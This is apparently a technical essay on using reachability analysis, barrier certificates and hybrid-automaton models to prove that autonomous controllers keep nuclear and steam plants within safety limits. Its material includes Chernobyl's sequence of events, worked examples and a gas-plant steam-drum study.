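The overtemperature trip allows for a power imbalance between the top and bottom of the core, but a skew from side to side is harder to detect. Westinghouse analyses the withdrawal of a single control rod, which concentrates power in the fuel around it. The trip may come too late to prevent up to 5 per cent of the fuel rods from falling below the DNBR limit.

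Westinghouse accepts this damage because it considers the event improbable. No single electrical or mechanical failure can withdraw one rod at full power. That would happen only if there were several wiring faults, or if operators made several serious errors and then repeatedly ignored the indications. But operators can deliberately move a single rod, because they need to retrieve one that has dropped. An autonomous controller with this ability could withdraw a rod because of a single fault in its policy. The designer would then need either a new argument that the event is improbable or a device that blocks the command.

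Xenon can leave the controller with no permitted command that keeps the plant within limits, as in the example of a return to full power at the xenon peak. No trip in these analyses measures xenon directly, and the protection system acts only when power, temperature or pressure has changed enough to trigger a trip.

Trip records can therefore fail to show how close a plant came to trouble. In *Issue 22 Inadvertent Boron Dilution Events*, NRC staff estimated with 95 per cent confidence that dilution causes accidental criticality no more than 9 times in 1,000 reactor-years. No such criticality had occurred that would allow a better estimate, so they graded past dilutions by how much shutdown margin remained at the end. The same grading would suit an autonomous controller, because its near misses might not appear in the trip statistics.

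### What each trip costs

A trip is a demand on equipment that can fail. The rods have to enter the core, and pumps, valves or natural circulation then have to keep it cool. If n is the number of trips needed per year, p_r the chance that the rods fail to stop the reaction, and p_c the chance that cooling fails afterwards, the expected number of serious failures per year is approximately

F = n (p_r + p_c)

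Suppose that p_r is 1 in 100,000 and p_c is 2 in 100,000. F is then 0.00003 for a reactor that trips once a year and 0.0003 for one that trips ten times a year. Across a hundred such reactors, the increase from one trip to ten shortens the expected time between serious failures from about 330 years to about 33.

The formula is crude because a failed trip does not always damage the core, and may do no harm at all if a faulty sensor caused the trip signal. Designers still take failed trips seriously. EDF Energy's *Risk reduction analysis (RRC-A)*, for the UK version of the EPR, includes cases in which the rods or the protection system fail, as well as a total loss of feedwater. A controller that relies on trips to correct its mistakes makes failed trips more frequent, even if the analysis of each trip is sound.

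After a successful trip, radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the earlier power:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.062 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor ran before shutdown, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the AP1000's heat output falls from 3,400 megawatts to about 34 megawatts an hour after shutdown and about 15 after a day. At atmospheric pressure, 34 megawatts can boil away about 15 kilograms of water a second.

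The controller can still do harm after the reactor shuts down if it can still operate pumps and valves. NRC's *Issue 185 Control Recriticality Following Small Break LOCA PWRs* concerns water with little boron that collects in the coolant circuit after a small leak. Starting a coolant pump too soon could sweep this water into the core and restart the chain reaction. An owners' group advised plants of one design to wait until the water had mixed before restarting the pumps. A reachable-set calculation that stops at the trip would leave out this hazard.

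### Chernobyl, step by step

At Chernobyl in 1986, operators brought a reactor into a state in which shutting it down was dangerous. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), revised the group's first account of the accident and moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design.

On 25 April the crew lowered the reactor to half power on the way to a planned shutdown and a turbine test. Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, recalls in *How it was* (1991) that the grid dispatcher then forbade further reduction until 23:00 because another power plant was late starting up. The crew therefore held the reactor at half power for about 11 hours, which affected its xenon level and the test conditions.

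Soon after midnight, power fell to 30 megawatts while the crew was switching from local to global power control. The group's first report had attributed this to operator error, but later investigators could not establish the cause. The crew withdrew rods to raise the power again. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they steadied the reactor at about 200 megawatts at 01:03. The test procedure called for 700 megawatts according to the IAEA, not the 800 given in the 2016 review. The crew changed the procedure on the spot. At the time, no rule prohibited continuous operation at such low power.

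By this point almost all the rods were out of the core. Operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in it, but later calculations found the equivalent of only eight. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the staff thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that withdrawing rods also increased the reactivity that the core gained when its water boiled. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value, which the protection system did not use.

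The crew was also running all eight coolant pumps instead of the usual six. At such low power, little cool water returned from the turbine, so the coolant entered the core close to boiling. Any rise in power would make more steam, which would add reactivity and raise the power again. When the test began, the four pumps powered by the turbine slowed, and more steam formed.

An operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40. The graphite section below each fully withdrawn rod had 1.25 metres of water beneath it, and pushing that water out added reactivity in the lower part of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to travel the full 7 metres of the core, so at a constant speed the graphite would have displaced the water in about three seconds. According to Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for excessive power and rate of power rise came three seconds after the operator pressed the button.

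The cause of the final power rise is still uncertain. The IAEA group thought the reactivity from the rods was probably decisive, but also pointed to the falling coolant flow. The timing is also disputed. A Soviet analysis annexed to the group's report found that no model produced the alarms within three seconds of the trip. A reply in Nuclear Engineering International argues that the clock recorded only whole seconds, so the true interval could have been almost four seconds.

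Engineers had discovered the effect of the graphite in 1983 at the Ignalina plant. The chief design organisation told other plants that it would restrict complete withdrawal of the rods, but never did. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. This was a belief about which states the plant could reach, and Chernobyl reached those conditions through steps that the rules mostly allowed.

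The details of Chernobyl do not apply to pressurised-water reactors, which lack these rods. Westinghouse also requires the AP1000's fuel and coolant temperature feedback to be negative at power during the first fuel cycle. But pressurised-water reactors also use some rods for both routine control and shutdown. In the automatic dilution case, the controller uses up the plant's ability to shut down while keeping power steady, though this takes hours and sets off alarms.

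### What passive safety changes

Passive safety systems use gravity, natural circulation or compressed gas instead of pumps and diesel generators. They weaken the concern about decay heat most. If passive cooling made p_c ten times smaller in the earlier example, ten trips a year would give an F of 0.00012 instead of 0.0003. That is still four times the original figure for one trip a year, because the rods must also work on every trip.

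Passive cooling protects much less against an unfavourable starting state or slow changes that cause no trip. The AP1000 is a passive design, but its accident analyses still depend on rod insertion limits and on an operator stopping a dilution. Passive equipment can also start at the wrong time. Westinghouse analyses accidental operation of the passive heat-removal exchanger. At power, this cools the water and adds reactivity, so a controller that can open the exchanger's valves has another way to raise power.

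The case for ignoring the controller's path is stronger for very small reactors. One hour after shutdown, the 22-megawatt Holos-Quad would produce only about 0.22 megawatts of heat, by the same decay-heat formula. If that heat can escape through the reactor's walls without any valve opening, cooling does not depend on the controller or on a safety system working when needed. The designer must still show that, whatever state the controller might leave the control drums in, they cannot add reactivity faster than temperature feedback and the shutdown system can counter it.

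## How are the reachable states of a plant computed?

To show that no sequence of drum movements, or of any other commands, can take a plant outside its limits, the designer has to calculate the reachable set or enclose it in a larger one. The calculation starts from the equation of motion given earlier, now with x for the plant state:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

One starting state x₀, together with one history of commands and one history of disturbances, gives a single trajectory, ξ(t; x₀, u, d). The states that the plant can occupy at exactly time t are

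Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t; x₀, u, d) : x₀ in X₀, and u(s) in U, d(s) in D for 0 ≤ s ≤ t }

with X₀ for the starting states and U and D as before. The any-command set is the union of these sets over the whole period from 0 to T:

Reach_[0,T](X₀) = ⋃ Reach_t(X₀), for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

The plant stays within its limits for that period exactly when this union has no state in common with the forbidden region.

### Why engineers enclose the set instead of computing it

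For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, looked for the boundary between the solvable and unsolvable cases among systems that switch between modes. According to Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, the problem is unsolvable in general even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. The question may still be answerable for a particular reactor, but no general-purpose tool can guarantee an answer. Computing the reachable states is also difficult because nonlinear equations such as the xenon balance seldom have solutions that anyone can write down for every possible command.

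Engineers therefore usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and may include others. If no state in this set is in the forbidden region, then no reachable state is either, and the calculation proves safety. *Hybrid Rebeca Revisited* (2024) points out that the proof holds only for the time span and number of mode changes that the calculation covered.

If the over-approximation does touch the forbidden region, the analyst can't tell whether the plant can reach any of the states there or whether they all belong to the excess. In *Formal Feature Interpretation of Hybrid Systems*, Bruto da Costa, Dasgupta and Frehse give an example from electronics, in which they used the program SpaceEx to compute an upper bound on the peak output of a 7-volt regulator. The bound was 12.65 volts with a coarse error tolerance and 9.12 volts with a tolerance a hundred times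 finer. If the limit were 10 volts, only the finer calculation would show that the circuit stays within it.

To prove that a plant can break a limit, the analyst needs either a set that lies inside the true reachable set (an under-approximation) or a single trajectory that crosses the limit. What is being proved also affects how to treat uncertainty. In a tutorial, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) shrink the reachable set to account for noise, keeping only the points well inside the boundary. That is reasonable for a robot that must be sure of reaching its goal, but a safety proof has to enlarge the set to account for noise.

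### A temperature worked by hand

Let x be the deviation of a coolant temperature from its target, in °C, with time in minutes:

dx/dt = −0.1x + v + d

The first term pulls the temperature back towards the target. The controller's command adds v, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5 °C per minute, and the disturbance d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The deviation starts within 2 °C of zero and must stay within 5 °C.

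At any given temperature, the fastest rise comes from v = 0.5 and d = 0.1. No trajectory can overtake the one that starts at 2 °C and keeps both at these values, so it gives the upper bound on x:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 0.6, and therefore x(t) = 6 − 4e^(−0.1t)

The lower bound is the mirror image of the upper bound. The plant can also reach every value in between, so here, unlike in most cases, the bounds give the exact reachable set. The upper bound passes 5 °C after 10 ln 4 minutes (about 13.9 minutes) and approaches 6 °C.

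Now suppose the controller follows the policy v = −0.1x. Within 2 °C of the target, this policy never requires more than 0.2 °C per minute, which is within the controller's authority. The equation becomes dx/dt = −0.2x + d, and the upper bound becomes 0.5 + 1.5e^(−0.2t).

| Minutes | Largest deviation, any command (°C) | Largest deviation, policy (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.05 |
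| 10 | 4.53 | 0.70 |
| 13.9 | 5.00 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 5.46 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5.80 | 0.50 |

Under the policy, the deviation never exceeds 2 °C, and its bound approaches 0.5 °C. The range from −2 to 2 °C is an invariant set, which means the plant never leaves it once inside. At 2 °C, the temperature falls by at least 0.3 °C per minute whatever the disturbance.

The any-command result also shows how to fix the problem. With v = 0.5 and no disturbance, the deviation would approach 5 °C but never reach it, so a breach occurs only if the command and the disturbance push in the same direction. If the hardware capped the command at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the two together could only approach 5 °C. The plant would then stay within its limit under any software, provided the model is right.

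### What simulation would have found

The usual way to test a controller is to simulate it many times. Each simulation follows one starting state and one history of inputs, and there are infinitely many of both. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, describes reachability computation as running all the simulations side by side. At each time step, the program computes every state that any allowed input can produce from any state found so far. This takes far more computation than one simulation, but it covers every starting state and input history.

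The temperature example shows how much random simulation can miss. If the simulator draws a new command and a new disturbance at random from their allowed ranges each minute, their effects mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the temperature deviation settles at about 0.66 °C. The 5 °C limit is more than seven standard deviations away, so a million simulated runs of two days each would almost certainly show no breach. Yet a controller stuck at its maximum command could break the limit in a quarter of an hour.

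Random runs do support a statistical claim. If 1,000 independent runs show no violation, the chance of a violation in any one run is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For the 48-hour runs that Beja-Battais and colleagues used, this allows roughly one violation in every two years of operation. The claim also applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the simulated ones, and an intruder or a software fault could create different conditions. An optimiser that searches for bad inputs would easily find the breach in the temperature example, but in a plant with many variables it may miss violations that exist.

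### Moving a set forward in time

Set propagation extends ordinary numerical simulation from single points to sets. The program divides the period into short steps. At each step it moves the current set according to the equation of motion, enlarges it to allow for disturbances and numerical error, and stores the result. The union of the stored sets encloses the reachable set. If a new set lies inside those already stored, the program can stop, because later steps will add no new states. Under the policy above, for example, the bound falls from 2 to 1.73 °C after one minute, which proves that the limit holds for all time.

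How much the computed set exceeds the true one depends partly on the step length. A simple program might apply the full push of 0.6 °C per minute throughout each step and ignore that the plant's own feedback reduces its effect before the step ends. The any-command bound then tends to 6.3 °C with one-minute steps and 6.03 °C with six-second steps, instead of 6 °C.

The simplest way to store a set of states is as an interval for each quantity, with a lower and an upper bound. Together, the intervals form a box. Boxes take little computation, but they don't record how the quantities depend on each other. For example, the policy's command always has the opposite sign to the deviation. A program that stores "deviation between −2 and 2" and "command between −0.2 and 0.2" as separate facts must still allow for a deviation of 2 with a command of +0.2, which the policy would never issue. The restoring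 term and this impossible command then cancel, and the computed bound grows by 0.1 °C every minute. It reaches the limit after 30 minutes, although the true bound is by then close to 0.5 °C.

Boxes also grow when the true set turns. As Maler notes, a rotated rectangle no longer lines up with the axes, so the program has to draw a larger box around it. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Xenon swings between the upper and lower halves of a reactor core can cause it. On a suitably scaled chart of axial offset against the xenon difference between the halves, an undamped swing moves the state in a circle. If a program starts with a square box, rotates it an eighth of a turn at a time, and draws a new box around the result each time, every box is √2 times as wide as the last. After one full swing, the computed set is 16 times as wide as the true one, which is still its original size.

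**Zonotopes.** A zonotope is a set built from a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_p, called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : each α_i between −1 and 1 }

The program moves a zonotope through one step of a linear system by multiplying the centre and each generator by the same matrix, so rotating the set doesn't enlarge it. It adds a disturbance by appending generators to the list. Shared factors also record how a command depends on the state. If the deviation is stored as 2α₁ and the policy's command as −0.2α₁, the program can't combine the largest deviation with a command that would increase it. The format is also compact, storing an eight-dimensional box in 72 numbers, whereas listing its 256 corners takes 2,048.

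The list of generators grows at every step, and a reactor calculation can need many steps. Neutron power responds within a second or less while xenon takes hours, so a calculation might cover ten hours in steps of a tenth of a second, which is 360,000 steps. A program can shorten the list by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one, but this brings back the wrapping effect. If each step's simplification widened the set by only 0.01 per cent, the set would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ over the whole calculation, unless the plant's own stability shrank it faster. For linear systems whose equations don't change with time, Althoff and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by tracking the effect of the starting states separately from that of the disturbances, so the program never has to transform a growing list. They say that linear systems with more than about 1,000 variables usually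 require an additional technique, such as reducing the model or splitting the system into parts.

**Linearisation error.** A reactor isn't linear. In the xenon balance, for example, the capture term contains the product of xenon X and neutron flux φ. If a and b are the fractional changes in X and φ from their full-power values, the capture rate relative to full power is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

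A linear model keeps a and b and drops their product, ab. When both changes are within 10 per cent, the dropped term is at most 1 per cent. But at the xenon peak after the cut to half power, a is 0.27 and b is −0.5. The linear model then gives a capture rate of 77 per cent of its full-power value, but the true figure is 63.5 per cent.

The program can keep its guarantee by working out the largest value the dropped term could have anywhere in the current set, and treating that as an extra disturbance. But a wider set allows a larger error, and the larger error widens the next set. Suppose that the temperature example under the policy had a nonlinear term, and that linearising it left an error of up to 0.05r² for a set reaching r degrees either side of the target. The computed bound would then obey

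dr/dt = −0.2r + 0.1 + 0.05r²

From 2 °C, the bound shrinks to about 0.59, but from 3.5 °C it grows without limit, even if the real plant is stable there. A calculation may therefore succeed for a small range of starting states and fail for a larger one.

The analyst can divide the starting states into smaller pieces and follow each separately. Halving the width of a piece cuts this kind of error to a quarter, but halving a set along each of eight dimensions makes 256 pieces. Alternatively, the program can keep the squared and product terms and use curved sets, which takes more computation per step. In 2021, Althoff and colleagues still listed large starting sets for nonlinear systems among the field's unsolved problems, and considered this problem especially relevant to neural networks.

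In some systems, raising any starting value or input can never lower any later value. Two trajectories then bound all the others, one with every starting value and input at its minimum and one with each at its maximum. The temperature example could be solved by hand because it has this property. Xenon doesn't have it, because a higher flux first burns xenon away and later produces more of it from iodine. The extreme xenon level may therefore come from a command history that changes direction partway through.

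### Working backwards from the limit

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the forbidden region and finds the states that lead into it. The analyst chooses a margin function l(x) that is positive within the limits and zero or negative in the forbidden region. In the temperature example, l could be 5 minus the size of the deviation. The value function V(x, t) is then the smallest margin the plant will have between time t and the end of the period T, if the controller does its best to stay safe and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. It satisfies

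∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

∇V · f is the rate at which the margin changes as the plant's state changes. The controller chooses u to make this rate as large as possible, while the disturbance d is assumed to make it as small as possible. The equation uses the smaller of the resulting rate and zero, so that a later recovery cannot cancel an earlier breach. A program solves the equation backwards from T, and the states where V is zero or less form the backward reachable set of the forbidden region.

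If the analyst also assumes the worst possible commands, by replacing max_u with min_u, the set contains every state from which some sequence of commands and disturbances leads to a breach. In the temperature example, with τ minutes left, this set contains all deviations of at least 6 − e^(0.1τ). A plant can still reach the limit from a deviation of 4.35 °C with five minutes left, or from 3.28 °C with ten. With about 18 minutes left, the set covers every permitted state.

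If the controller acts to keep the plant safe, the set doesn't grow at all. At 5 °C, with full cooling and the worst disturbance, the temperature changes by −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.9 °C per minute, so the controller can make it fall even at the limit. A filter that checks commands during operation can therefore allow much more than a ban on every state from which a breach is possible.

The method handles opposing inputs and nonlinear equations without linearising anything. But the program normally stores V at every point of a grid, so the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In Kuwajerwala and Chen's example of a car with two position coordinates and a heading, 41 points per dimension make about 69,000 grid points. The state of a pressurised-water reactor, as described earlier, has at least eight dimensions, which would make about 8 trillion grid points at the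 same resolution. At 8 bytes per number, storing V for a single moment in time would take about 64 terabytes.

Georgia Tech's *Reachability Theory*, an undated introduction, puts the practical limit at three or four dimensions. Faster computers raise this limit only slightly. Kuwajerwala and Chen mention software that uses graphics processors to run up to 200 times faster, but adding two dimensions with 41 points each multiplies the number of grid points by 1,681. An analyst would therefore have to reduce the plant to a few variables and then bound the effect of everything left out. A proof also has to allow for the numerical error the grid introduces.

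### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that the plant can't cross a boundary, without calculating where it goes inside it. The analyst looks for a function B(x) that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every forbidden state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is decreasing along every possible trajectory: ∇B · f(x, u, d) < 0 for all allowed commands and disturbances.

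A trajectory that starts where B is negative or zero then has no way to reach a state where it is positive. For the temperature example under the policy, B = x² − 4 works. It is zero at 2 °C either side of the target, and there

dB/dt = 2x(−0.2x + d) ≤ −1.6 + 0.4 = −1.2

So the deviation can never pass 2 °C. The proof has no time steps, no accumulated error and no end date.

If the controller can issue any command, no barrier can exist for the 5 °C limit, because the plant can reach it. If the limit were 6.5 °C, B = x² − 6.2² would be a valid barrier, since at 6.2 °C the feedback of −0.62 outweighs the largest push of 0.6.

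Finding B is difficult. For a plant with many variables, the analyst chooses a form, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and a solver searches for suitable coefficients. If the search fails, the plant may be unsafe, or the boundary may need a more complicated shape. Althoff and colleagues say that success depends on how far the reachable states lie from the unsafe ones and on how complicated the reachable set's shape is. A single barrier also usually describes the set too roughly for an operator to judge how much margin remains.

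### Plants that switch between modes

A reactor doesn't follow one equation all the time. Rods start and stop, valves open, and a trip changes everything at once. A hybrid automaton describes such a plant as a set of modes, each with its own equation of motion. A guard is the condition for switching from one mode to another, a reset is a sudden change in a variable at the switch, and an invariant is a condition that must hold while the plant stays in the mode. (This is a separate use of the word from "invariant set".)

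*A New Verification Method For Embedded Systems* calls a reactor cooled by two rods a traditional example of such a system. Bruto da Costa and colleagues take the example from *Automatic Symbolic Verification of Embedded Systems*, by Alur, Henzinger and Ho. The controller inserts one rod when the temperature reaches 550 degrees and removes it when the temperature falls to 510. Only one rod can be in at a time, and each must rest after use. If the temperature reaches 550 while both rods are still resting, the reactor must shut down.

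The usual equations are below, in the benchmark's own unit of time.

| Mode | Equation | Mode ends when | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rod | dx/dt = 0.1x − 50 | x rises to 550 | 10 ln 5 = 16.09 |
| Rod 1 in | dx/dt = 0.1x − 56 | x falls to 510 | 10 ln 5 = 16.09 |
| Rod 2 in | dx/dt = 0.1x − 60 | x falls to 510 | 10 ln 1.8 = 5.88 |

Two clocks, c₁ and c₂, measure the time since each rod left the core. Each clock resets to zero when its rod leaves the core, and the guard allows a rod to be inserted only when its clock has reached the required rest time.

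The durations follow from the equations. With no rod in, dx/dt = 0.1(x − 500), so the distance above 500 degrees grows as e^(0.1t) and takes 10 ln 5 to go from 10 to 50. The same exponential growth takes the distance below 560 from 10 to 50 with rod 1 in, and the distance below 600 from 50 to 90 with rod 2 in.

Suppose the controller alternates the rods and both are rested at the start. After rod 1 comes out, the reactor heats up, rod 2 cools it, and it heats up again before rod 1 is due back. Rod 1 therefore rests for

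16.09 + 5.88 + 16.09 = 38.07

Rod 2 rests longer than rod 1, for 3 × 16.09 ≈ 48.28 time units, because rod 1 takes longer to cool the reactor. Alternating the rods therefore avoids shutdown indefinitely if the required rest is at most 20 ln 5 + 10 ln 1.8, or about 38.07 time units. With the switching temperatures fixed, no other order allows a longer required rest, because a rod used twice in a row rests for only 16.09 time units between uses.

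Bruto da Costa and colleagues describe a version that requires 20 time units of rest, so the alternating controller has a wide margin. RWTH Aachen's *rod reactor*, a published version of the benchmark, also reports that shutdown is not reachable.

These figures don't apply to a real plant. With no control rod inserted, this reactor heats faster as it gets hotter, which is the opposite of the feedback in a pressurised-water reactor at power. The benchmark is useful because the exact answer is known, so an analyst can check how close an approximate method comes to it.

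Alur and colleagues' program, HyTech, accepts only systems in which linear constraints govern the variables and their rates of change. One way to fit the benchmark into this form is to replace each equation with a range of constant speeds. Between 510 and 550 degrees with no rod in, the temperature rises by 1 to 5 degrees per time unit, so heating takes at least 8 units. With rod 2 in, it falls by 5 to 9 degrees per unit, so cooling takes at least 4.4. This guarantees rod 1 a rest of 20.4 units. The crude model proves the 20-unit case, but only just. Dividing the temperature range into bands, each with its own range of speeds, brings the result closer to the exact one:

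| Temperature bands between 510 and 550 | Longest rest time proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 31.1 |
| 40 | 37.2 |
| Exact equations | 38.07 |

With a required rest of 30 units, shutdown is unreachable, but analysis with either the one-band or the two-band model would find that it might be reachable. Each extra band adds modes to the automaton. This takes little extra computation with one variable, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

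Switching also multiplies the sets a program has to follow. Set propagation produces a chain of small sets, and several may overlap a guard. If five sets pass through each switch and the program follows each separately, ten switches produce almost 10 million sets. The program can merge them into one larger set at each switch, but this increases wrapping. This is much less of a problem in the two-rod benchmark because every trajectory switches at exactly 550 or 510 degrees, which removes any spread in temperature.

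According to Althoff and colleagues, most simulation tools make a switch as soon as its guard condition is met, while most reachability tools allow the switch to happen then or later. Unless a model of a reactor trip also forbids the plant from staying at power beyond the setpoint, the computed set will include trajectories in which the trip never happens.

The benchmark's safety also depends on the controller's policy. Shutdown is unreachable under the alternating policy, but easy to reach if the controller may move the rods at any temperature, as long as it respects the 20-unit rest. For example, at 520 degrees it could briefly insert and remove rod 1, then do the same with rod 2. The hardware permits each command. Both clocks would then be near zero, and the reactor would reach 550 degrees in about 9 time units. Neither rod would be available for almost 20, so the reactor would shut down.

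For a 20-unit rest, the backward reachable set has a simple formula. With no rod in the core at temperature x, shutdown is unavoidable if

max(c₁, c₂) + 10 ln(50 / (x − 500)) < 20

At 530 degrees, for instance, the reactor is about 5.1 time units from 550, so it is beyond rescue if both clocks read less than 14.9. Identifying such a state requires the clock readings as well as the temperature.

Bruto da Costa and colleagues searched an adapted version of the benchmark for the temperatures at which such points of no return occur. SpaceEx gave a range of 549.9 to 599.9 degrees, and a solver that searches for individual trajectories gave 550 to 600. Both ranges start at about 550 because the search was limited to temperatures of 550 or more. With the usual equations, the wasteful controller above passes the point of no return at 520 degrees.

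If the plant can reach 600 degrees, a range with an upper end of 599.9 isn't an over-approximation, because it leaves out some reachable states. Bruto da Costa and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited precision with which the programs store numbers. The solver also tolerates small errors in the equations, so its figure of 600 may not be exact either. A program meant for a safety proof has to round every bound outwards, because an inward error of a tenth of a degree can leave out the states that break a limit.

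## Has the calculation been done for a real plant?

The two-rod benchmark has one temperature and two clocks, far fewer variables than any power station. In *Formal Analysis of Drum-Boiler Units to Maximize the Load-Following Capabilities*, El-Guindy, Han and Althoff (2016) applied set propagation to part of a working plant, the 450-megawatt München Süd station in Munich. The plant is gas-fired, not nuclear, and uses the hot exhaust from one turbine to make steam for another. The researchers studied the drum, the vessel in which steam separates from boiling water, and showed that its water level stays within limits during the largest load change the grid operator can request, provided the model's error never exceeds a bound taken from plant records.

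### The steam drum at München Süd

The water level must stay within 300 millimetres of its target. If it goes too high, water spills into the superheater, which heats the steam further on its way to the turbine. If it goes too low, the tubes that boil the water overheat and can burst. The boiler shuts down automatically at either limit, and it did so several times under the original controller, a standard industrial type. *Control and Stability of Power Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Elguindy, 2017), the first author's doctoral thesis, reproduces plant records in which the gas turbine shut down too.

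The level is hard to control because it depends on the steam bubbles under the surface as well as on the amount of water. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure falls and the bubbles expand, so the level rises, or swells, although the drum is losing water. A controller that measured only the level would cut the feedwater just when the drum needed more. Adding cold feedwater condenses some of the bubbles, so the level falls, or shrinks, before the extra water raises it.

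El-Guindy and other engineers designed a controller that uses a mathematical model to estimate quantities it can't measure, such as the volume of the bubbles. It replaced the old controller in November 2014 and held the level much closer to its target during large load changes. But the operators doubted its safety because its commands depended on the model. They had already turned down a version whose settings would change with operating conditions, because they considered it too complex and too hard to run on the plant's control system.

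The reachable-set calculation was meant to answer these doubts. Its model has 11 state variables:

- Four describe the boiler: pressure, total water volume, the share of steam in the tubes where water boils, and the volume of bubbles under the surface.
- One is the heat flow from the gas turbine's exhaust.
- Four describe the feedwater and steam valves and the commands to them.
- Two are running totals of the pressure and level errors, which the controller uses to remove lasting deviations.

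Computer scientists had already analysed a simpler steam-boiler benchmark many times, but Elguindy criticises it for leaving out shrink and swell.

The full equations were too slow to use, because an ordinary computer took 57 minutes to compute the reachable set for the first ten seconds. The researchers therefore replaced them with a polynomial that matches them closely around a gas turbine output of 95 megawatts, the middle of its range. A second-order polynomial contains squares and products of two variables, and a third-order one adds cubes and products of three.

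Using a polynomial in place of the full equations makes it quicker to bound the linearisation error, which the program does at every step using the model's second derivatives. These are constants in a second-order polynomial, but in the full equations they are long expressions that the program has to bound over the whole current set. Even with the third-order polynomial, bounding the error took 96 per cent of the computing time.

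| Model | Largest pressure error (bar) | Largest level error (mm) | Period computed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.110 | 21.8 | not given | not given |
| Second-order polynomial | 0.053 | 14.3 | 5 minutes | 41 seconds |
| Third-order polynomial | 0.051 | 14.1 | 5 minutes | 206 seconds |
| Full equations | 0.038 | 10.6 | 10 seconds | 57 minutes |

The second-order model is almost as accurate as the third-order one and five times faster.

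### Building the error set from plant data

The errors in the table come from comparing each model with data from the plant, which El-Guindy collected over a year while working there. The data cover gas turbine outputs from 70 to 120 megawatts. The comparisons used records of two to five hours, with load changes of different sizes and speeds.

During each comparison, the model also received the measured pressure and level. The difference between these measurements and the model's predictions, e, continually corrected the model's state:

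dx̂/dt = P(x̂, u) + L e

Here x̂ is the model's estimate of the plant state, P is the polynomial, u stands for the power demand and the targets for pressure and level, and L is a matrix that sets how strongly each error corrects each variable. Without this correction, small errors could build up over several hours.

For pressure and level separately, the researchers found the largest absolute error, γ, at any time in any record, and allowed future errors to take any value between −γ and γ. These two intervals form the error set E. To decide whether they had enough records, they doubled the number and stopped if the area of E grew by no more than a small fraction, such as 0.1 per cent.

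A future load change has no measurements, so the reachable-set calculation treats e as a disturbance that can take any value in E at any moment. If the plant starts within the assumed range and the future error stays within E, the estimate x̂ stays inside the computed set. The measured level can differ from the estimate by up to γ, so with the second-order model, the measured level's bounds must be about 14 millimetres wider on each side.

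The researchers call their construction of the error set "systematic but not formal", because no formal method exists for translating reality into mathematics. The computation after this step is a proof, but the claim that future errors will stay within E is an extrapolation from past ones. The doubling test can't establish that E is large enough. If one load change in 1,000 produces an unusually large error, and the researchers compare 50 records with 100, there is about a 90 per cent chance that neither set contains such an event and the test can't detect that E is too small. The largest load changes also produced the largest errors, so the bound depends most on the records of those changes. The researchers suggest that a safety factor could widen E, but their results use the errors in the table.

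### The result for a 40-megawatt load change

The grid operator can ask the plant to raise or lower its output by 40 megawatts with five minutes' notice. The researchers computed the reachable set for a rise from 70 to 110 megawatts and a fall from 110 to 70, both at the maximum rate of 8 megawatts a minute. They allowed the starting pressure to vary by 0.1 bar either way, and the volumes of water and bubbles by half a cubic metre each. The program moved the set forward in one-second steps. In both directions, the computed water level stayed within the 300-millimetre limits.

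This is a policy set, and the demand follows a fixed ramp, so the result doesn't cover a demand that reverses halfway. At 8 megawatts a minute, the ramp lasts all five minutes of the calculation, so any later movement of the level is left out. A longer calculation could cover both cases, but it would take more time and its bounds might be wider.

The computation is fast enough that the plant could check each request before carrying it out. The check would finish more than four minutes before the end of the notice period with the second-order model, and about a minute and a half before it with the third-order model. El-Guindy and colleagues say the check could run alongside the existing control system, but they don't report installing it.

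They also compare their method with simulating every combination of extreme starting values. The 11 variables give 2,048 combinations, which would take about 17 minutes at 0.49 seconds each. A computer with several processors could run them in parallel and finish in time, but the simulations would still cover only the extreme combinations, each with one history of errors.

### What carries over to a nuclear steam generator

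In a pressurised-water reactor, the steam generators also hold boiling water whose level shrinks and swells, and a level that falls too low normally trips the reactor. El-Guindy and colleagues cite four papers as evidence that poor level control often causes emergency shutdowns in thermal plants, and three of them concern nuclear steam generators. The method would carry over directly. An analyst could write the steam generator's mass and energy balances, simplify them to a polynomial, measure the errors and propagate the set under the existing level controller. Load changes take minutes in both kinds of plant, so the number of time steps would be similar.

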